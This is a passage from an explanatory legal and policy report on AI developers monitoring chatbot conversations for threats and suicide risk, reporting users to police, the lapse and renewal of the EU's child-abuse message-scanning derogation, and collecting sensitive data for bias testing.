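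The case for testing is strongest when the developer can name the failure it is looking for, draws a recent sample of the size the search requires and deletes the text after checking its forecasts. The case is much weaker for an open-ended archive, because the ChatGPT dispute shows how such an archive can be exposed and OpenAI's results suggest that older conversations add little to the forecasts. Conversations about suicide and mental illness remain the hardest case under the GDPR, because a model's mistakes there can lead to deaths and neither current law nor the member states' proposal clearly allows developers to use these conversations without explicit consent.

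## May a developer watch conversations for danger and call the police?

A developer that monitors conversations for danger is looking for the one user who is planning an attack, and it might pass that person's name to the police. It therefore can't work only with anonymous conversations, as it can in a replay test, which only measures how often a model fails. US law generally permits this monitoring and reporting, and leaves the decision to the developer. EU law probably permits a developer to scan for planned violence and to report a specific emergency. Scanning for signs of suicide is legally much riskier in the EU, because those signs are health data.

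### How monitoring works

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "threat of violence". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists other tools the company uses alongside them, including reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

A message that looks harmless on its own can be worrying as part of a pattern, within a long conversation or across several. A developer can find such patterns only if it keeps old conversations, or at least a record of earlier flags. This kind of monitoring is therefore hard to reconcile with storage limitation and zero data retention.

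When the software flags a conversation, trained staff read it together with the surrounding messages. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or ask for a deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. In a deeper investigation, OpenAI's staff rate the danger against set criteria, and mental health specialists help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. It does not require the user to have mentioned a target, a weapon and a date, because someone planning an attack may never tell a chatbot all three.

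The police can also contact the developer first. Anthropic answers government requests for user data only if they come with valid legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena, except in emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, along with 146 requests for content and 620 for other data. These figures do not include cases where OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative.

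### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 10 of them are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which would be a very good result for software that has to interpret ordinary language. It flags 9 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

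The general formula for the share of correct flags is:

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous conversations the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of innocent ones it flags. If *p* is one in a million, catching all 10 dangerous conversations instead of 9 would hardly change the result. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one innocent conversation in a million, about 1,100 times fewer than in the example.

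Human review removes most, but not all, of the errors. The last row of the table shows the result if reviewers recognise eight of the nine dangerous conversations and mistake 1% of the innocent ones for real threats.

| Stage | Dangerous conversations | Innocent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Referred to the police after review | 8 | about 100 |

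At five minutes per conversation, this review would take more than 800 hours a day, the work of over 100 full-time employees. The police would still receive about 100 reports a day about innocent people. Reviewers could apply a stricter standard, but they would miss more real threats.

A second classifier would cut the 10,000 false flags to about 10 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but the same conversations are likely to fool both. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that people use chatbots to write crime novels, act out video game scenes and vent their frustration. If one classifier mistakes a thriller writer's draft for a real threat, the other probably will too.

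The legal tests of necessity and proportionality do not set a maximum error rate. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the automatic screening of air passengers' data, under strict limits, even though at least five in six of the people the system flagged were wrongly identified. The court required a person to check each match before the authorities act on it. Governments ran that system, so the ruling applies to a developer only by analogy, and a classifier whose flags are wrong 99.9% of the time is much harder to defend.

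Some stages also intrude on users more than others. Software that scans a conversation and keeps no record of the result affects each user very little, even though it scans everyone. An employee reading 10,000 innocent conversations a day is a more serious intrusion, which the developer has to justify by the gravity of the harm it is trying to prevent. A search for planned massacres might be justified, while a search for drug use with the same error rate probably would not be. A false report to the police is the most serious intrusion because it can bring armed officers to someone's home. Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect people, so reporting users to the police automatically is especially hard to defend.

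### What US law permits

A developer in the United States needs permission both to read messages and to disclose them. Some exceptions in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act allow only one of these, and Congress wrote the exceptions with telephone calls and email in mind.

Consent is the broadest exception, since it covers both reading conversations and disclosing them. It is doubtful whether accepting a privacy policy counts as consent, but consent is easier to establish for chatbots than for email, because an email involves a second person who may not have agreed. The user is the only person in a chatbot conversation, and the developer can argue that it is the other party.

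That argument is weaker when another company builds the developer's model into its own service, because customers may think they are dealing only with a shop or a telephone company. California law requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. In 2025 a federal court there allowed a lawsuit against Google to proceed over AI tools it supplies to other companies' call centres.

The exception for the ordinary course of business protects a provider's routine handling of messages, but courts disagree about its limits. In a 2013 case about Gmail, a federal judge in California declined to dismiss claims that challenged scanning emails for advertising, because a company can run an email service without such scanning. Checking for dangerous use is closer to the core of a chatbot service, since the model could otherwise give the user harmful instructions. The exception therefore gives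 fairly strong support for automatic safety scanning but little for calling the police.

A provider may also do what is necessary to protect its own rights and property. This applies to users who attack the service or open accounts with stolen credit cards, but it fits a planned school shooting poorly because the shooting threatens other people rather than the developer's rights or property.

The emergency exception is the strongest basis for a report to the police. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* quotes the current wording, which lets a provider disclose the contents of messages if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. De Mello Barreto uses the word "immediate" in describing the rule, but the danger does not have to be immediate. The exception also covers danger to the user, and an honest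 mistake does not make the disclosure illegal.

The exception, however, permits disclosure but not the scanning that comes before it, so the developer still needs consent or another exception to scan. It also covers only disclosure to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an American federal, state or local body. A developer that wants to warn Canadian police would have to rely on the user's consent or go through American authorities.

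These disclosure rules may not apply to some chatbots. For services that store or process data for the public, the Act restricts disclosure only if the provider has no authority to access the contents for other purposes. A developer whose terms let it review conversations for safety can reasonably argue that it has this authority, though it would still have to keep its privacy promises.

Human review can also help a later prosecution. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched to known illegal images, because no Google employee had looked at them. If a developer's staff have already read a threatening message, the police can usually read it without a warrant.

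### The Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, she added the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote in the arrest report that Anthropic's system had flagged the statements and that a human review team had then reported them. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September. The court set her arraignment for 2 November.

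Anthropic had not commented publicly by early October, so this account of its monitoring comes from the police. The company's privacy policy lets it share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. The policy is broader than the emergency exception in the federal Act because it covers harm to property. Anthropic would therefore need the user's consent to its terms, or another exception, to report a threat only to a building.

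A threat to shoot people, followed by a message about a new gun, is about as clear a case as a reviewer could expect to see. The criminal charge is less straightforward. The Florida statute requires the writer to send the threat in a manner that lets another person view it, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). The woman told deputies that she used AI like a diary, and *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes her as apparently unaware that employees could read her chats. A prosecutor could reply that the privacy policy disclosed this. On that argument, monitoring would help create the crime it detects, because the same words in a paper diary would have had no other reader.

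At least three such conversations had reached the police since August, according to *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (Downing, 2026).

### Monitoring under European law

The EU's confidentiality rules may not cover an ordinary chatbot conversation, because they protect exchanges between people and a model is not a person. But a recital to the 2018 law that defines communications services says that messages involving a company can count as such exchanges if a human is on at least one side. A lawyer could therefore argue that a chat is a message from a user to the developer.

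The argument would probably not help the user much, because the ePrivacy Directive forbids interception by outsiders and, on this reading, the developer is the recipient. The developer of an ordinary chatbot therefore has a good case that it may scan conversations without breaking the directive, whichever reading a court adopts.

The directive is more likely to restrict other designs. ChatGPT has offered group chats since November 2025, and these carry messages between people, much as messaging apps do. Those apps have needed a derogation to scan messages. OpenAI could try to argue that group chat is only a minor addition to another service, which the definition excludes. A separate rule in the directive requires consent before a company reads information stored on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. A developer that moved its classifier from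 its servers to users' phones would have to satisfy that rule.

The GDPR applies in any case. Legitimate interest is the natural legal basis for monitoring, but the Court of Justice held in its 2023 Meta judgment that a commercial company cannot, in principle, rely on an interest in helping the police to fight crime, because that is unrelated to its business. The court also rejected the protection of life as a basis for processing everyone's data as a general preventive measure. A developer should therefore base its scanning on an interest of its own, such as stopping people from using its product to prepare attacks.

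Reporting a specific case is easier to justify. Recital 50 of the GDPR recognises a developer's legitimate interest in telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases. If staff find a user who seems about to kill someone, the developer can also rely on the potential victims' vital interests.

EU law may even require a developer to report a danger to the authorities. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The article covers hosting services of every size, although Van Dort describes it as a duty of large platforms. A hosting service stores information at its users' request, as a chatbot that saves people's conversations arguably does. OpenAI's *Transparency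 Report 2025*, published by its Irish company under the same Act, suggests that OpenAI accepts the Act covers at least part of its service. Where Article 18 applies, the developer has a legal obligation to report, which is a valid basis for the report under the GDPR. The Act imposes no general duty to search for such information and forbids member states to impose one.

British law is more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of recognised legitimate interests, which include preventing crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. A company that needs personal data for one of these purposes does not have to weigh its interest against the user's. Canada's federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must then tell the person whose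 information it disclosed, in writing and without delay.

### Detecting suicidal intent

Developers generally treat users who may harm themselves differently from users who threaten others. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reported that OpenAI, citing privacy, does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police. ChatGPT instead suggests crisis lines and encourages people to contact someone they trust. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may alert the parent when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, though the parent cannot read the conversation. In April 2026, the company announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact to notify.

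Monitoring for suicide risk produces a smaller share of false alarms than monitoring for planned massacres, because suicidal thoughts are far more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 10 million users, that would be 15,000 people. A classifier as accurate as the one in the earlier example would find 13,500 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other users, so more than half of its flags would be correct.

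The law is less favourable, at least in the EU. The GDPR's definition of health data includes information about mental health, and the Court of Justice interprets it broadly. In 2024 the court held that an online order for medicine that only pharmacies may sell is health data, even if the customer needs no prescription. A label marking a user as a suicide risk reveals far more about their health. The court also held, in the Meta judgment, that the ban on using special category data applies whether or not the information is correct, so the 10,000 wrongly flagged users have the same protection as those flagged correctly.

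The developer therefore needs an Article 9 exception. The one for vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. It could cover someone who has stopped responding after an overdose, but it can't cover a scan of every user, because nearly all of them could answer a request for consent. A national law on substantial public interest could provide an exception in countries that have one. Otherwise the developer needs explicit consent, which is easiest to get for features that people switch on themselves, such as the trusted contact.

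These rules have affected at least one product. In November 2017 Facebook announced plans to extend its software for detecting suicidal posts to most of the world but not to the EU. The software sent worrying posts and comments to reviewers, who could contact emergency services. Reports at the time attributed the EU's exclusion to its rules on using sensitive data to profile people. In 2020 Facebook introduced a limited version in the EU that could automatically hide or remove posts about self-harm, without the human review that led to emergency calls elsewhere.

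The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. In January 2026 the company introduced age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 so that ChatGPT can apply stricter protections. It announced that users in the EU would get the feature some weeks later because of "regional requirements", so it delayed the feature rather than refusing to offer it. OpenAI did not name the requirements, and age is not special category data, so the delay cannot be attributed to the rules on health data.

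The Facebook case suggests that legal risk depends on what a developer does with a desperate message beyond replying to it. If the model only replies with the number of a crisis line, the developer need not record anything about the user's mental state. The risk grows when the software attaches a warning to the account, and grows again when staff read the conversation. But those steps could also bring help to someone who ignores the number.

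### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-known case of a developer that did not call the police comes from Canada. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school before killing herself.

OpenAI's software had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, after she described scenes of gun violence, and about a dozen employees reviewed the messages, according to Van Dort. O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the account but had found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police. After the police published her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account despite the ban.

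O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the original account if it discovered it today. According to the letter, this revision began "several months" earlier, so some of it may have preceded the shooting. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

Canadian law did not require OpenAI to make a report, and it is uncertain whether one would have saved lives. Diab notes that the police already knew the killer well. They had answered several mental health calls at her home and had once seized guns there, which they returned after the lawful owner petitioned. But officers who knew this history could have understood more from her messages than OpenAI's reviewers could.

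British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, arguing that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge killings (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). This allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has yet tested it. If the province wins, the courts will have created something close to a duty to report without a new statute.

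The messages would show how reasonable OpenAI's decision was, but the province's attorney general complained that the company had refused to hand them over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Privacy rules meant to protect users can thus also protect a developer's judgment from scrutiny.

### Should developers have to report threats?

Van Dort argues that legislators should not leave these decisions to companies, which have no clear guidelines and whose mistakes can lead to deaths. She proposes a duty modelled on American law against child sexual abuse material. Developers would report serious threats to a central tip line, and independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. As with abuse material, the law would not require companies to search for threats.

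A central tip line could also connect warnings about the same person from several companies, when no single warning would be alarming enough alone. De Mello Barreto observes that a person banned by one developer can move to another, which has no way of knowing about the ban.

Critics reply that threats are not comparable to abuse images. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026. Software can recognise many known images by their digital fingerprints, but it cannot identify a future murderer that way. Diab argues that even health professionals, who know a patient's history and may know about access to weapons, find it hard to assess threats, while a developer sees only fragments of text. Companies that face penalties for failing to report would pass on doubtful cases to protect themselves, and the police would have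 to sort them out. Diab adds that a panel of experts would not solve this, because it would receive the same fragments.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that a reporting duty for chatbots would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he sees no significant difference between such a duty and asking Google to monitor people's emails and report on them. Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, reports that Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, fears governments would keep finding new reasons to demand personal data.

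Taylor Owen, a media scholar at McGill University, answers in the same article that companies already monitor conversations, and that the public does not know on what terms. De Mello Barreto expects the opposite effect from the one Geist fears. If companies only have to report what they find, some may monitor less, or move to encrypted systems that they cannot monitor at all.

Both predictions can be right, depending on how legislators write the law. Companies have a reason not to look for threats if the law punishes them for hiding those they know about, and a reason to scan everything if it punishes them for missing threats. Prosecutors are already adding to the pressure to scan. In a criminal investigation of OpenAI, Florida demanded the company's policies on user threats and on reporting crimes, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI,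 ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office.

The threshold for reporting matters more than whether the law imposes a duty to report. Even if Canadian law had required companies to report imminent and credible threats in June 2025, OpenAI could still have decided not to report this one, because it judged the threat neither imminent nor credible. Van Dort concedes that her proposal might not resolve such cases. A lower threshold might have covered this case, but it would also have sent the police to many more people who were writing fiction or were briefly angry. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who advises the Canadian government and supports regulating chatbots, told Osman that any legal threshold would have to be very narrow.

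The Canadian government tried persuasion before Bill C-34 raised the question of compulsion in Parliament. It asked OpenAI to re-examine cases the company had flagged over the previous year and asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess OpenAI's new procedures, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Diab prefers voluntary standards developed with the police and health professionals.

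Geist wants companies to disclose their standards, by law if necessary. This is the strongest proposal because the others depend on it. To choose a threshold sensibly, legislators would need to know how many conversations each developer's staff read, how many they refer to the police and how many of those referrals turn out to be justified. Developers could publish all three numbers without identifying any user.

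## What happened when message scanning lost its legal basis in Europe?

The EU law that allowed email and messaging companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse expired at the end of 3 April 2026, so the scanning became unlawful the next day. Legislators restored the permission on 31 July, and it will expire again on 3 April 2028. A similar gap opened in December 2020. These two gaps are the best-documented case of an automated safety measure becoming unlawful overnight.

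### How the scanning works

Companies use three techniques. The oldest, hash matching, finds copies of known illegal images by their digital fingerprints. A child-protection organisation maintains the database of fingerprints, and nobody can reconstruct a picture from its fingerprint. Common tools also recognise a picture after someone has resized or slightly changed it, but they cannot find an image that is not yet in the database.

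Image classifiers are meant to fill that gap. They estimate from a picture's features how likely it is to show abuse, so they can find recent material whose victim may still be in danger. They can also mistake innocent pictures of children for abuse. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his small son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. Though those photographs were in cloud storage, a classifier for private messages can make the same mistake.

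The third technique looks for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse the child. The software searches text and account data for warning signs, such as a large age difference between two people writing to each other.

Official figures on the scanning tools' accuracy are few and hard to compare. The main ones come from the European Commission's 2022 impact assessment and rely largely on tests by the tools' makers.

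| Technique | What it finds | Accuracy in the 2022 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Known images and videos | At most 1 false match in 50 billion |
| Image classifier | New images and videos | 99.9% of flags correct, with 80% of illegal images found |
| Grooming detection | Suspicious conversations | 88% of flags correct |

The first figure is a share of innocent images, while the other two are shares of flagged items, so they depend on how much illegal material the test contained. If half the images in the classifier's test were illegal, these results would mean that it wrongly flags about 0.08% of innocent images. On a messaging service where one image in a million is illegal, it would find 8 of the 10 illegal images among 10 million and flag about 8,000 innocent ones. The half-illegal test is only an illustration, but a figure of 99.9% is clearly a poor guide to how the classifier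 would perform on ordinary family photographs.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports in 2024 from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for suspected abuse material, and found that about 48% of them did not concern a crime under German law. This figure is not an error rate for any single scanning technique, because the reports also covered public posts and stored files, and some of the material may have been illegal in the United States but not in Germany.

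### Why scanning needs an exception

Until 20 December 2020, only the GDPR governed this scanning, so a company could try to justify it on the basis of legitimate interest. On 21 December, a new definition of communications services brought web-based email and messaging under the ePrivacy Directive. Article 5(1) of the directive protects the content of messages, and Article 6(1) protects traffic data, such as who wrote to whom and when. The ban on scanning was a side effect of legislators wanting messaging apps to follow the same privacy rules as telephone companies.

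Member states could have made exceptions in national law, but not all of them did. The EU therefore adopted Regulation 2021/1232, which temporarily suspended the two articles for companies searching for child sexual abuse. It was meant to last until the EU had a permanent law, and legislators extended it once, in 2024.

| Period | Legal position of scanning unencrypted private messages |
|---|---|
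| Until 20 December 2020 | Allowed if it complied with the GDPR |
| 21 December 2020 to 1 August 2021 | Forbidden unless national law made an exception |
| 2 August 2021 to 3 April 2026 | Allowed under Regulation 2021/1232 |
| 4 April to 30 July 2026 | Forbidden unless national law made an exception |
| 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028 | Allowed under Regulation 2026/1881 |

The derogation removes only one of two legal obstacles to scanning. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), the regulation now in force, states in a recital that it does not provide a legal basis under the GDPR, so a company still needs its own. The regulation also acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of every user of the service, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

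The conditions are detailed. According to the text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), a company that scans messages must:

- use the least intrusive technology available, and only to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse;
- assess the effects on privacy and consult its data protection authority beforehand;
- have a person confirm any new image or suspected grooming before reporting it;
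- tell users about the scanning and give them a way to complain;
- delete the data on a suspected case within 12 months at the latest;
- publish a yearly report that includes the number and rate of false alarms for each technology.

Software that scans text may detect patterns that point to abuse, but it must not be able to deduce what the conversation is about. The regulation does not cover audio.

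These rules do not require companies to scan messages, but a company that scans must report every verified suspicion without delay to the police or to an organisation such as NCMEC.

### How the permission lapsed and returned

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to extend the 2021 regulation by two years. Member states' governments supported the proposal unchanged. On 11 March 2026 Parliament also backed an extension, but only until August 2027 and with a narrower scope. The talks failed on 16 March, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported. Ten days later Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

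Scanning became unlawful because the old regulation expired and the three institutions could not agree on the terms of an extension. None of them had set out to end scanning altogether.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced on 4 April that they would continue scanning. They accused the EU of an "irresponsible failure" to give them legal certainty, according to Manaud in *four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*. Three days later, the Commission declined to comment on whether this was legal. The companies' legal position was weak. The new regulation's recitals state that companies cannot rely on the GDPR to justify such scanning without a derogation or a national exception. The regulation also does not retroactively legalise scanning done during the gap. The companies may have judged that stopping would do more harm, to children or to their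 own reputations, than a privacy complaint would.

Parliament's rejection in March would normally have ended the matter. EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, reports in *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) that Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, suggested that the governments press ahead anyway. On 2 July the governments adopted their own position, which sent the text to a second reading in Parliament. At that stage a text passes unless an absolute majority of members, which was then 360, votes to reject or amend it.

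On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 voted against rejection. More than 100 did not vote, and rejection fell 46 votes short of the threshold. Three amendments failed in the same way. One would have limited scanning to specific suspects and received 322 votes. The other two would have banned searches for unknown images and for grooming, and fell 15 and 14 votes short.

Parliament passed one substantial change, which excludes messages protected by end-to-end encryption. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read these messages, so the company cannot scan them on its servers. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) records that the exclusion covers any communication to which such encryption "is, has been or will be applied". EDRi reads these words as also ruling out client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks a message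 before encrypting it.

The governments accepted the amended text on 23 July but said this did not settle their position on a permanent law (CADE, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, 2026). The Official Journal published the text on 28 July as Regulation 2026/1881 (Europalov, *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet*, 2026), and it took effect three days later. The regulation still does not cover WhatsApp or Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The exclusion changes little for services that already encrypt everything, but it confirms that a company can lawfully end its scanning by switching on encryption.

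### What happened to the number of reports

The best-known figure for the first gap is a fall of about 58% in reports relating to EU countries, from NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, gives the period as 18 weeks in its statement *EU failure on temporary derogation puts children at risk* (2026). The gap lasted about 32 weeks, so the figure covers a little over half of it.

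NCMEC obtained this figure by counting the reports it received. Much of the fall probably came from Facebook, then by far the largest source of reports, which switched off its scanning of European messages in December 2020. Google, Microsoft and several others continued scanning. The 58% fall is therefore good evidence of what happens when the largest reporter stops, but a poor basis for predicting the effect of other legal changes.

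No comparable figure seems to be public for the second gap. The fall may well have been smaller, because this time Meta, which owns Facebook, continued to scan. Meta had also begun to encrypt private Messenger chats by default in December 2023, so the law no longer determined whether it could scan them. NCMEC's regular data may not show whether the fall was smaller, because it is published by half-year and the gap ran from April to July. Those figures could also change for other reasons.

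Even an exact count of reports would not show how many children the scanning protected, because a report may concern a picture from the 1990s whose victim the police identified long ago or a child who is being abused now. Changes in counting practices also affect the totals. Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could now combine reports about the same widely shared image. A fall in reports during a legal gap also does not mean that there was less abuse, because companies may have switched off the software that would have found it.

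Better evidence would be the number of children whom the police identified because of a report and would not otherwise have found. The regulation requires member states to publish yearly statistics on reports, children identified and offenders convicted, starting by the end of July 2027, but these will not separate out the children whom the police would have found by other means. Companies must publish their first reports, with false alarm rates, by the end of January 2027. The Commission's review is due a year later, about two months before the derogation expires, which leaves almost no time to use its findings in deciding what comes next.

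### The arguments for and against scanning

Child-protection organisations argue that many victims cannot report abuse themselves. A small child whose abuser is a parent will not contact a hotline, and the people who exchange the pictures have no reason to. In such cases, an automatic match may be the first sign anyone outside the home receives. Scanning clearly provides many leads that no other source does. But victims, other users and undercover officers also provide leads, so the Commission overstated the case in April when it called proactive scanning "the only way to find out about the abuse".

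Before the derogation expired, 247 organisations condemned the coming gap as "deeply alarming and irresponsible". The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, warned of the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. In National Coalition Deutschland's *Europa schaltet die Erkennung von sexualisierter Gewalt gegen Kinder auf Plattformen ab* (2026), child-rights groups in Germany demanded a permanent legal framework. Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere* argues that the tools and the people willing to use them already exist, and only a clear legal basis is missing. Thorn is a non-profit, but it develops detection software, so it has an interest in the outcome.

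EDRi objects that the companies search everyone's messages without any grounds for suspicion. On this view, scanning is like opening every letter in a post office to find a few criminal ones, and a good purpose does not make it proportionate. EDRi also fears that people will come to see mass scanning as normal. Critics also argue that children need confidential messages too, and the regulation's recitals support this point. A victim may want to write to a trusted adult, a counsellor or a lawyer without a company's software scanning the message.

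EDRi concludes from the July votes that Parliament has no majority for mass surveillance. The votes support this on searches for unknown images and grooming, since clear majorities of those voting wanted to ban both. They do not show that Parliament opposes all scanning, because its March position would have allowed some to continue.

Much of the disagreement comes from a trade-off between the techniques. Hash matching makes very few mistakes and reveals nothing about messages that don't match, but it finds only material that someone has seen before. Image classifiers and grooming detection are more likely to lead to a child who is in danger now, but they also expose more innocent people to suspicion. The case for allowing hash matching is therefore considerably stronger than for the other two, though a law that allowed only hash matching would miss some of the children who most need help.

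### Negotiations on a permanent law

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent regulation that would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including on encrypted services. Parliament and the governments have both rejected scanning encrypted messages, and the remaining dispute is about unencrypted ones.

The governments' position of November 2025 contains no compulsory scanning orders, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. The governments want to make the present voluntary arrangement permanent. Parliament, which is more concerned about privacy, wants to keep compulsory orders. These orders would need a judge's approval and would apply to particular users, whereas a voluntary arrangement leaves companies free to scan everyone.

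Tar (2026) reported in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* that negotiators had reached compromises on almost everything except detection by the end of June 2026. In a further round on 29 September, they agreed only on the tasks of a new EU centre against child sexual abuse. Rudl (2026) describes in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* a compromise proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' meetings until the end of the year. Companies would have to draw up "search plans" describing their technology and their safeguards against mistakes. A search could target specific parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. The governments worry that a search limited to individuals would find less material than voluntary scanning does now.

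Ireland hopes to conclude the talks on 8 December, but positions have hardened, according to a German diplomatic letter quoted in Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Parliament's lead negotiator has accepted compromises that the other political groups' negotiators reject. Ireland considered approaching the groups' leaders instead, though it denies having done so. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court. The IWF warns that the same legal uncertainty could return if the institutions do not agree before April 2028.

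### Consequences for AI monitoring

The derogation applies only to child sexual abuse, so it is of little use to a developer that wants to look for other dangers. Suppose an AI company runs group chats between users and wants to scan them for plans to build a biological weapon. If the ePrivacy Directive covers these chats, the company needs the users' consent or an exception in national law. Even a new derogation with the same conditions might not help, because developers increasingly use language models to monitor conversations. These models work by interpreting what people mean, and the present rules forbid text-scanning software that can deduce the substance of a message.

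The two gaps probably did not affect the monitoring of ordinary chatbot conversations. But message scanning became unlawful in 2020 because the legal definition of a communications service changed, and a court ruling or a new statute could make chatbot monitoring unlawful in the same way.

Facebook stopped scanning in the first gap and, as Meta, continued in the second, so the protection children received depended partly on how much legal risk one company would accept. Companies can also stop while scanning is lawful, because the derogation permits scanning but does not require it. In April the Commission complained that child protection "should not be subject to autonomous business decisions by companies", yet the derogation it had proposed to extend leaves the decision to them.

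An expiry date is useful because it forces legislators to reconsider an intrusive measure. But if they cannot agree, the measure becomes unlawful, even when most of them want some version of it to continue. A developer whose monitoring depends on a temporary exception should therefore be able to switch that monitoring off in the affected countries and have other safeguards ready, such as a model that refuses dangerous requests and an easy way for users to report abuse.

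## May testers collect data on race, health or religion to find bias?

Testers in the EU may collect data on ethnic origin, health or religion to find and correct bias in an AI system if no other data would work and they meet six conditions. This exception has no expiry date, unlike the one for message scanning. The AI Act of 2024 originally limited the bias exception to developers of high-risk systems. Since 27 July 2026 it has also covered developers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI systems in their work (deployers). US law rarely prohibits collecting such data, but it restricts what a company may do with the results.

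### Why the test needs group labels

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose 200 of 1,000 job applicants for interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 800 | 176 | 22% |
| Ethnic minority | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

An employer that does not know the applicants' ethnic origin sees only the total in the last row. A model that selected 160 majority and 40 minority applicants, 20% of each group, would produce the same total. With the labels, the employer can see a gap of ten percentage points, which would arise by chance about once in 600 such samples. The gap does not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify the criteria behind it.

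Deleting ethnic origin from the model's inputs does not solve the problem, because other inputs, such as a postcode, can act as proxies for it. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, gives an example based on an audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live with their parents receive less money, and the agency looked for students who falsely claimed to live elsewhere. Its system used the student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home.

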